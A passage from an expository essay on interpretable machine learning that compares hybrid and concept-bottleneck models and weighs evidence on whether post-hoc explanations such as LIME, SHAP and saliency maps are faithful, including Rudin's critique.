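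Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2024) adapted CORELS, the rule-list algorithm, to this design. The designer sets a minimum coverage, and the algorithm searches for the best list that reaches it. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce one of their lists, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

```
IF       no prior crimes and aged 30 or over           → no
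ELSE IF  more than 5 prior crimes and aged 24 to 30    → yes
ELSE IF  1 to 3 prior crimes and aged 30 or over       → no
ELSE                                                   → random forest
```

A lawyer can read the prediction for a 45-year-old with two prior crimes directly from the rule list. Every rule requires an age of at least 24, so a 22-year-old always gets an opaque decision, whatever their record. The list shows who gets an opaque decision, but the only reason available to them is that no rule applied.

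Vernon, Masuyama and Nojima (2024), in *Integrating White and Black Box Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a more informative reason. They first train a small decision tree to do the task, and label each training case easy if the tree gets it right and hard if it gets it wrong. They then train another small tree, the grader, to tell easy cases from hard ones. New cases that the grader classifies as easy go to the first tree, and those it classifies as hard go to a random forest.

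Across the 14 datasets tested, the forest handled between 9 and 68 per cent of cases. In identifying gases from sensor readings, the small tree alone was 73 per cent accurate. The combination was 95.5 per cent accurate and sent 37 per cent of cases to the forest. On blood-donation data, the combination was slightly less accurate than the tree alone, at 75.3 against 77.6 per cent. A person whose case goes to the forest can read why the grader classified it as hard, but that does not explain the forest's prediction.

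These hybrids need post-hoc explanation only for cases that the rules don't cover. There they need it as much as any black box does, if the people concerned are to learn anything about the reasons. Simple rules would often get these cases wrong, so the average coverage may overstate how much the readable part helps in disputes.

### Unequal access to readable decisions

The list with the age limits suggests that a hybrid can give some groups readable decisions much more often than others. Suppose it handles 500 people from group A and 500 from group B, and its rules cover 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. Coverage is then 80 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B, a gap that a designer would miss by looking only at the overall figure of 60 per cent.

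Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured this gap for four ways of building hybrids, including Wang and Lin's and two versions of the adapted CORELS. They compared groups by age, gender and race, using records of 7,214 Florida defendants, 48,842 people in the census income data and 208,358 people in a US employment survey. With each method, they trained 10,010 models on resampled data and kept those whose accuracy was within about 1 per cent of that of a reference model with similar coverage.

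Most settings produced substantial gaps in coverage between groups. In several, the gap was close to 100 points, so the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With Wang and Lin's method, African-American defendants in the Florida data generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

The gaps were largest when overall coverage was between 25 and 75 per cent. This is partly arithmetic. If two groups are the same size and overall coverage is 10 per cent, the gap cannot exceed 20 points, but at 50 per cent it can reach 100. The pattern still matters in practice, because a designer who chooses a hybrid usually wants each part to handle a substantial share of cases.

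Two models with similar accuracy also often differed in whether they gave a particular person a readable decision, so whether someone got one could depend on which model was used. Jabbar Zare and colleagues score this inconsistency for each person from 0, when all the models assign the person to the same component, to 1, when half assign the person to the rules and half to the black box. Scores were again higher at intermediate coverage.

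To reduce the gap between groups, a modified version of the adapted CORELS algorithms rejects any rule list whose gap in the training data exceeds a set limit, such as 5 points. This also reduced the gap in new data, with little change in accuracy and at most a few extra rules. The predictions often became fairer too. In one comparison at high coverage, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 cut the average difference between groups in the share of actual reoffenders the model identified from about 25 points to about 18. The limit did not address the lottery for individuals.

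All three datasets are standard test sets for fairness research, and the most extreme gaps may be rarer in carefully designed models. Wider coverage also does not always benefit a group, since a readable rule can be harsh. But the results are good evidence that an assessor should ask for coverage by group, which only requires counting who in each group met a rule.

### Concept bottlenecks

In rule-based hybrids, each person's prediction comes from either the readable part or the opaque one. A concept bottleneck uses both for every prediction. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, mainly for images, where a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes its general form:

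image → encoder → concept scores → predictor → answer

The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into scores for named concepts, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized" for a photograph of a bird. The predictor uses those scores to identify the species. Training requires images labelled with both the right answer and every concept, and experts usually supply the concept labels. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the answer, so that the score for "black wings" reflects whether the bird has black wings.

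Suppose a bottleneck for knee X-rays has two concepts, bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and its predictor computes

log-odds of arthritis = −2 + 3 × (bone spurs) + 1.5 × (narrowed joint)

The encoder gives bone spurs a score of 0.2 and a narrowed joint a score of 0.8. The log-odds are −2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = −0.2, a probability of 45 per cent. A radiologist sees clear bone spurs on the X-ray and changes the first score to 1, which raises the log-odds to 2.2 and the probability to 90 per cent. The radiologist can make this correction in ordinary medical terms, without changing the network.

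The step from concepts to answer is readable here because it is a short sum. Some bottlenecks use another neural network for that step, and then people can read the concept scores but cannot see how the model combines them. The encoder is opaque in either case. A radiologist often doesn't need an explanation of the encoder, because they can compare its score for bone spurs with the image. That check works less well for a concept that people cannot see, such as a patient's general frailty.

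An encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on features unrelated to it. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work by Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), who found this using saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels a network responds to. Saliency maps are a post-hoc method, so these researchers used post-hoc explanation to find a fault in a model designed to make it unnecessary.

### Leakage

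A concept score can also carry information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a set of photographs contains equal numbers of crows and ravens, and the only concept is "black wings". All the birds have black wings, so the true concept cannot distinguish them, and the best predictor using it would be right half the time. But suppose the encoder has learned to score crows 0.99 and ravens 0.90. The predictor can use this difference to identify every bird correctly, while a person reading the scores sees only that each bird has black wings.

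*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best predictor that uses the true concepts, which is 50 percentage points in the example. According to the paper, corrections may also make a leaky model worse. If an expert sets "black wings" to exactly 1 for every bird, the predictor will probably call them all crows, and accuracy will fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

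Information theory gives another measure. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does:

leakage of a concept = I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the bird example, the true concept contains 0 bits of information about the species and the score contains 1 bit, enough to decide between two equally likely options. A similar metric measures how much more information concepts contain about each other than their true values do.

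Ordinary accuracy tests do not expose leakage, because the hidden information usually helps the model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak, and suggests predicting the answer from only the concepts that should be least relevant. If the predictions are better than the true values of those concepts allow, the concept scores must contain other information.

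*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the image or the answer, so high accuracy means the model is passing on information in some other way. One type of model leaked strongly in the paper's tests because its final layer could read the answer from small differences in the concept scores.

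A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much their concepts reveal about the answer. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, the leakiest design 0.108, and a design called ECBM only 0.002. ECBM's concepts leak almost nothing because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

Most researchers treat leakage as a fault, but Espinosa Zarlenga defends some of it, arguing that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a dataset about animals has no label for scales, a model limited to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting the scores carry some extra information, but training the model to give good answers also when an expert has corrected every concept. Such a model, Espinosa Zarlenga argues, can be accurate and still respond properly to corrections.

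This defence is reasonable if the aim is a tool that doctors can correct, but weaker if the aim is to find out what a model relies on, because the extra information has no name. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions when its list of concepts is incomplete. But if the concepts are strictly yes or no and the predictor is a short sum, a reader can still reproduce every prediction exactly. An incomplete list makes that model less accurate but no harder to read.

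### Side channels

Some designers openly give the predictor extra information through a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that goes from the image to the predictor without passing through the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, explain that a side channel can raise accuracy to the level of a black box, but that the predictor may end up not using the concepts at all.

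Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's numbers with values that do not depend on the image, then counting how many predictions stay the same. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 60 per cent. Models they trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task for which the concepts were sufficient. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model will use the side channel only when the concepts are insufficient.

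Adding a penalty for relying on the side channel helped. In one test, the model classified people in celebrity photographs as young or not, using a simple weighted sum as its predictor. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights were on unnamed numbers from the side channel. With it, the largest weights were on concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent.

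The penalty reduced accuracy much more when the answer depended on a complicated combination of concepts. For example, no weighted sum of two concepts can express that exactly one of them is present, so a model with a simple predictor has to work this out in its side channel. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, models that used weighted sums were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Making the predictor easier to read can therefore move more of the computation into the side channel, which nobody can read.

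Debot and Marra also show that correcting concepts by hand is an incomplete test, because a model may respond well to corrections and still get much of its information from the side channel. An assessor needs to know how often the predictions change when that channel is removed. When they do change, the concept scores only partly explain the decision, and the rest needs another explanation.

### Known equations with a learned correction

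Engineers often know most of the answer before they train anything. They can write down the physics and let a network learn only the error that the physics leaves:

prediction = known equation + learned correction

Basic physics gives a car's stopping distance as v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the grip between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second with a grip of 0.7, the equation gives 29.1 metres. Measured distances differ from this because of tyre temperature, load and the state of the brakes, so an engineer trains a small network to predict the difference. For one car, the network adds 3.4 metres, making the prediction 32.5 metres.

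Anyone can check the 29.1 metres, but the network produces the 3.4-metre correction without an explanation. An assessor may not need one if the correction has a limit. If the designer restricts it to 5 metres either way, the prediction must lie between 24.1 and 34.1 metres, whatever the network outputs. That guarantee helps someone set a safe following distance, although it does not show that the correction is right. Without a limit, the correction could outweigh the physics on an unfamiliar road, and an assessor would have to test or explain the network like any other black box.

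Training both parts together can also make the readable part misleading. With a grip of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the equation gives 34.0 metres, and a correction of −1.5 metres gives the same prediction of 32.5 metres. Data from this one speed cannot show which grip is right. The network may compensate for an error in the equation, much as correlated features can compensate for errors in each other's weights in a linear model. Engineers can reduce the problem by measuring the grip separately, or by penalising large corrections so that the equation accounts for as much of the result as possible.

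The accuracy Zhou and Köhler gained with their vehicle model shows that such corrections can be worthwhile. The design only works where somebody already knows a good equation. No accepted formula predicts who will repay a loan or commit a crime, so the design offers little for the decisions Rudin's argument mainly concerns.

### Whether "grey-box" names one kind of model

One way to compare these designs is to imagine removing each part after training.

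| Design | Without the opaque part | Without the readable part |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | Predictions stay the same | No predictions |
| Rules and a black box | Predictions only for cases the rules cover | The black box can handle every case |
| Concept bottleneck | Predictions only if people enter the concepts by hand | No predictions, except through a side channel |
| Equation and correction | Rougher predictions | Corrections with nothing to correct |

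The grey-box models in the table seem too different from one another to be a single kind, halfway between white and black. A student tree is a white box trained to imitate a black box. A hybrid whose interpretable part covers 5 per cent of cases is a black box for the other 95 per cent. A concept bottleneck with a strong side channel may look readable in every case but be readable in only a few. "Grey-box" describes what went into these models, but an assessor has to know which part produced the decision in question.

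Authors also define "grey-box" differently. Grau and colleagues use the term only for white-box models that learn from a black box's predictions. Pintelas and colleagues use it for any combination of black-box and white-box models, which would include a plain average of a neural network and a linear regression. They say that even LIME, which fits a readable model to a black box's behaviour near one case, can count as grey-box.

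In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) separate readable designs from post-hoc explanation by testing whether changing the readable component would directly change the output. Editing a student's tree, a hybrid's rules, a concept score or a physical equation can change a prediction. LIME fails this test because editing its small model changes only the explanation. Gao and colleagues still class models with side channels as readable by design, but say that their readable structure matches what the model computes less closely.

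If LIME counts as grey-box, running it on any black-box model would make that model grey-box. The term would then cover both models with a readable part that helps make the decision and opaque models with an explanation attached, and Rudin's argument depends on distinguishing between the two.

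## Post-hoc explanations and whether they are faithful

A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model does not change the model, so it helps an assessor only if it describes that model accurately. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are not faithful enough to rely on. The best-known types are LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and saliency maps, which fail in different ways because they describe different things about a model.

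### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small readable model to a black box's behaviour around a single case. Suppose a black box has classified a message as being about atheism. LIME explains the classification in four steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the message, each with some of its words deleted at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
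3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, using no more than a set number of words, such as ten.

The words in the sum and their weights are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words. In symbols, it looks for the small model g with the lowest value of

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

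Here f is the black box, and πₓ measures how close each copy is to the original case x. L is the squared error between f and g, with closer copies counting for more, and Ω is a penalty for making g complicated.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that classified messages as being about atheism or Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The model was only 57 per cent accurate on web pages about the same two subjects.

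LIME's results depend on which altered copies of the input it happens to draw, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty this adds. The results also depend on how quickly the copies' weights shrink with distance from the input, which the user has to choose.

SHAP avoids that choice by using a formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. As *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes it, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. To find a feature's share, imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time. The share is the change in the prediction when that feature appears, averaged over every possible order:

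φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction.

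Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases and averages the results. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A model with M features also has 2^M possible sets of features, more than a billion when M is 30, so the software usually estimates the SHAP values from a sample of these sets.

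### Counterfactuals and saliency maps

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For a rejected loan applicant x, a search program looks for the nearest applicant x′ whom the model would approve:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve

Someone has to define the distance d, for example by deciding how many dollars of debt count as much as one late payment. They may also rule out changes the applicant cannot make, such as becoming younger. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a simple, similar method that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction flips. It did poorly on decision trees, where changing one feature often has no effect until another changes too.

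Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation by submitting the altered application. If the model approves it, the explanation is exactly true, but it covers only one change. The bank might also have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $3,000 more, and whoever writes the explanation chooses which change to mention.

The simplest saliency maps shade each pixel by its gradient, which is the rate at which the score for, say, "husky" changes when that pixel changes slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several refinements. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the maps. GradCAM takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network.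 Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the real one:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

These methods need access to the network's internals, whereas LIME and the general version of SHAP need only its outputs.

### One explanation for two models

Two small models show how much an explanation can leave out:

f = x₁ · x₂

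g = 1.5·x₁ + x₂

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, both models give 6. With a baseline of zero, each feature counts as 0 until we reveal it. For f, revealing x₁ first adds nothing, because 2 × 0 = 0, and revealing x₂ then adds 6. In the other order, x₂ adds nothing and x₁ adds 6, so each feature adds 3 on average. For g, each feature adds 3 in either order. The Shapley values are therefore 3 and 3 for both models.

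If x₂ falls to 0, the first model gives 0 and the second gives 3. Someone who had only the explanation could not have predicted these outputs, because the same pair of numbers fits both a model in which the features work separately and one in which neither has any effect without the other.

Other methods give different numbers at the same point:

| Method | f = x₁ · x₂ | g = 1.5·x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
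| Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Gradient | 3 and 2 | 1.5 and 1 |
| Gradient × input | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |

The gradient distinguishes the two models, but it describes only how they respond to tiny changes in their inputs. Assuming that f keeps its slope of 2 as x₂ falls from 3 to 0 gives the right answer only because f is linear in x₂ when x₁ is fixed.

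All the figures in the table are correct. The Shapley values for f follow exactly from f's outputs, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* goes too far in saying that SHAP explanations have no formal relationship to the model. The Shapley values fail to describe f because two numbers cannot express how f combines its features.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin mainly has in mind explanations that use a second model to imitate the black box. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. If they cannot replace the black box in this way, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Rudin concludes that if people cannot know whether an explanation is correct, they cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the black box either.

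Rudin also argues that an explanation can have high fidelity, meaning that it reproduces a model's outputs, and still be unfaithful to how the model works. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a second model could imitate the black box fairly well by predicting rearrest for Black defendants. The second model's explanation would be "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the black box never used race.

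In Rudin's view, ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. It fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and effects of age that a linear model misses can show up as effects of race. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

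*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* adds the objection that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is a serious problem for a defendant who wants to dispute the reasons for a score. The paper concedes, however, that Rudin's advice assumed designers could still choose a readable model, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

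### From "sometimes wrong" to "not to be trusted"

Rudin's argument about perfect explanations assumes that an explanation has to reproduce the whole model. A tested counterfactual is exactly true without doing so. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model. They claim only that LIME is faithful near the case it explains.

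The 90 per cent argument also holds only if nobody can tell which tenth of the explanations is wrong, and anyone who can run both models can tell by comparing their outputs. If the black box rejects an applicant whom the explanation model would approve, the lender knows the explanation is wrong for that applicant. In 1,000 decisions, the lender could discard about 100 explanations and keep the other 900. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly propose measuring how well LIME's small model fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

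This check does not establish that the other 900 explanations give the right reasons, because the explanation that cites race would pass whenever the two models agreed. Rudin's race example is therefore a stronger objection than the arithmetic. An assessor can sometimes test whether the model uses race by looking at the list of inputs, or by changing the entry for race and running the model again. But the assessor must first suspect the explanation, and testing gets harder when a model has hundreds of features that might stand in for race.

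It also matters which applicants the errors affect. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority group, an explanation model with 90 per cent fidelity could be wrong about all 100 of them. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, cite research suggesting that explanation methods may work better for some groups than for others.

How much error people can accept in an explanation depends on what they use it for. An engineer looking for faults can work from an unreliable clue, because further tests will confirm it or rule it out. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might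 be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same pictures, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

The students could see the fault because LIME displays patches of an image, and the fault occupied one. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that labelled sepia-toned photographs "retro", since no single patch would be responsible. In another test, LIME found more than 90 per cent of the features that mattered to a model. But they could run this test only on small logistic regressions and decision trees, where they already knew which features mattered.

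Unlike the engineer, a defendant who receives a false reason for a score doesn't benefit from most other defendants receiving true ones.

### Testing saliency maps

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output, and recalculated the maps at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

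Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture and needs no training. A doctor might find such a map of an X-ray convincing because it follows the outline of the lungs, but the map would look almost the same for a network with random weights.

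With Integrated Gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the shape of the bird in the test picture remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye can mislead.

Later work qualified these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that random weights changed the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed the test. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of network and found that the maps changed a great deal when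 the weights were random.

Failing the test is good evidence that a map cannot help anyone debug the network, at least on that task. A map that passes depends on the weights but may still highlight the wrong pixels.

A saliency map may explain very little even when it highlights the right pixels. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the image the network used, but not how it used that part. Rudin also criticises researchers for publishing maps only for the correct label, which hides this problem.

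### Models built to hide discrimination

People can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP fail. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that people can build discriminatory models whose explanations look harmless. This is possible because both tools rely partly on a model's outputs for artificial cases, which may look quite unlike real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to make the tools harder to fool with such models.

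Whether an explanation is faithful matters most when a company produces it and gives it to a regulator or a court. A hospital looking for faults in its own model has no reason to deceive itself, but if it bought the model, the supplier might have a reason to deceive it. A published rule list is safer because an assessor can read any rules that discriminate. The assessor still has to check that the company uses the rules it published.

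### Explanations that disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had received two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards refusal or against it.

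Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients, on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the news articles. When the researchers compared each method's 11 most important words, most pairs had fewer than one in ten of these words at the same rank in both lists.

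For images, how closely the explanation methods agreed depended heavily on what counted as a feature. When LIME and SHAP ranked patches of an image, the correlation between their rankings was 0.90. When Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, it was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues ran an online study in which about 25 researchers and practitioners judged that 68 per cent of the pairs of explanations they saw for the COMPAS network mostly or completely disagreed. The study also asked participants how they settled such disagreements. In 86 per cent of the answers, they described an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or admitted to having none.

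Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. At (2, 3), the gradient of x₁ · x₂ ranks x₁ above x₂, while the Shapley values are equal. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and the Shapley values compare the prediction with a baseline. But users may read every ranking as showing what mattered most, and then pick the one they like. A company that wants to justify a decision could do this deliberately.

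*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree, which would save users from having to choose between explanations. But two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so agreement is not evidence of faithfulness.

### Limits on what attributions can tell

The two models with the same Shapley values are examples of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each feature a number and are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function.

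For any such method, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any model behaviour near a given case can occur with any number assigned to a given feature. This holds for any sufficiently flexible class of models, including neural networks of moderate size. The number alone is therefore not enough to establish whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

They express this in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has some property:

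specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance that the test detects the property when the model has it. Specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the property's absence. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and the theorem means that no test of this kind can guarantee better.

A feature's Shapley value may not show how changing that feature would change the prediction. In a model with one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose such a model predicts a drug's benefit from its dose, and the predicted benefit peaks at 50 milligrams. If the predicted benefit is 8 for a patient taking 60 milligrams and the average is 5, the dose gets an attribution of +3. A doctor might take this as a reason to raise the dose, although raising it would reduce the predicted benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that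 made a related assumption, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded much to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

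These results are strong evidence against using Shapley values to advise people on how to change a decision. They do not show that the values are false, since Shapley values are only meant to divide up the prediction's distance from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler way to find out what a change would do, by changing the feature many times and running the model each time. They also note that most attribution methods work correctly for linear models.

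Later results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving each feature its own score fails even for very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving the whole group one score instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a multiple of another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

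Training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different members of a correlated pair. If a lender retrains its model each month, the model might rely on income in May and on rent in June. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance must then change between the two months. Readable models have this problem too, since their weights can shift in the same way. But anyone comparing two readable models can see that the model has changed, whereas someone who sees only two rankings cannot tell whether the model changed or the explanation method was unreliable.

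### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

The best recent evidence for post-hoc explanations comes from Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reasoned that if an explanation really describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. Their method for SHAP has three steps:

1. Calculate SHAP values for many training cases.
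2. For each feature, sort the cases into 20 groups by the feature's value and average the SHAP values in each group, which gives a curve.
3. For a new case, read off the value on each curve and add them up.

The result has the same form as a GAM, but the curves come from explanations of the black box instead of from the outcomes. Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets and four types of black box, including random forests and neural networks. Eight of the datasets involve yes-or-no outcomes, for which they report AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

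| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

A partial dependence curve plots the model's average prediction as one feature is set to each value in turn for everyone in the data. Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve to check that the rebuilt predictors depended on the content of the explanations. The predictions then became worse than a constant guess.

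Selbæk and Hammer think these results favour black boxes with explanations over Rudin's approach, because a user keeps the black box's higher accuracy and can still learn nearly as much from the explanation as from a readable model. They add that the results do not settle the dispute, which also involves audits and people's ability to contest decisions.

The figures can also support Rudin. The directly fitted additive model did slightly better than the one rebuilt from SHAP, and people can read exactly how it makes its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to interactions between features, which separate curves cannot express, so the explanations leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate.

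AUC also makes the rebuilt predictors look closer to the black boxes than they are, because even the linear model scored 0.883. Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt predictors with the black boxes' own predictions across the 13 datasets. The SHAP version reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in those predictions, and the LIME version reproduced 54 per cent.

Correlated features are another difficulty. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if a model's features are independent, no other sum of single-feature curves comes closer to its predictions than the sum of its partial dependence curves, but this no longer holds when the features are correlated. They estimate the loss at 1 to 2 per cent for typical correlations, based on artificial data with a correlation of 0.3. The loss was larger on the real datasets, where stretching or shrinking each curve to fit the model better raised the share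 of variation that partial dependence reproduced from 70 to 81 per cent. For SHAP, the share rose only from 80 to 82 per cent.

They also left out one dataset because partial dependence described one of its models so badly that the error dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed a clear example of the failure their theory predicts. Because the method averages SHAP values over many people, it tests explanations of a model's overall behaviour more than the individual explanation a rejected applicant would receive.

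### Explanations as idealisations

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) by comparing them with scientific models. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the law helps people understand how real gases behave. Fleisher argues that an explanation model can misrepresent a black box and still give people a genuine understanding of it. This fits Lundberg and Lee's definition of an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model".

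If Fleisher is right, Rudin cannot reject an explanation just because it differs from the black box. But physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, for instance at very high pressure, and they can measure the error. A lender using SHAP could similarly report how much of its model's variation the curves reproduce. A regulator could then use them to see how income affects approvals in general, while knowing that the curves might be wrong about an applicant with an unusual combination of income and debt.

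An idealisation also has to keep whatever the user is asking about. The gas law leaves out the size of molecules, so it cannot be used to find out how large they are. Similarly, the explanation that cites race might be good enough for forecasting how many defendants a black box will label high-risk, but it is useless to a judge who wants to know whether the black box uses race, because it gives the wrong answer to that question.

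## Whether transparent models are less accurate

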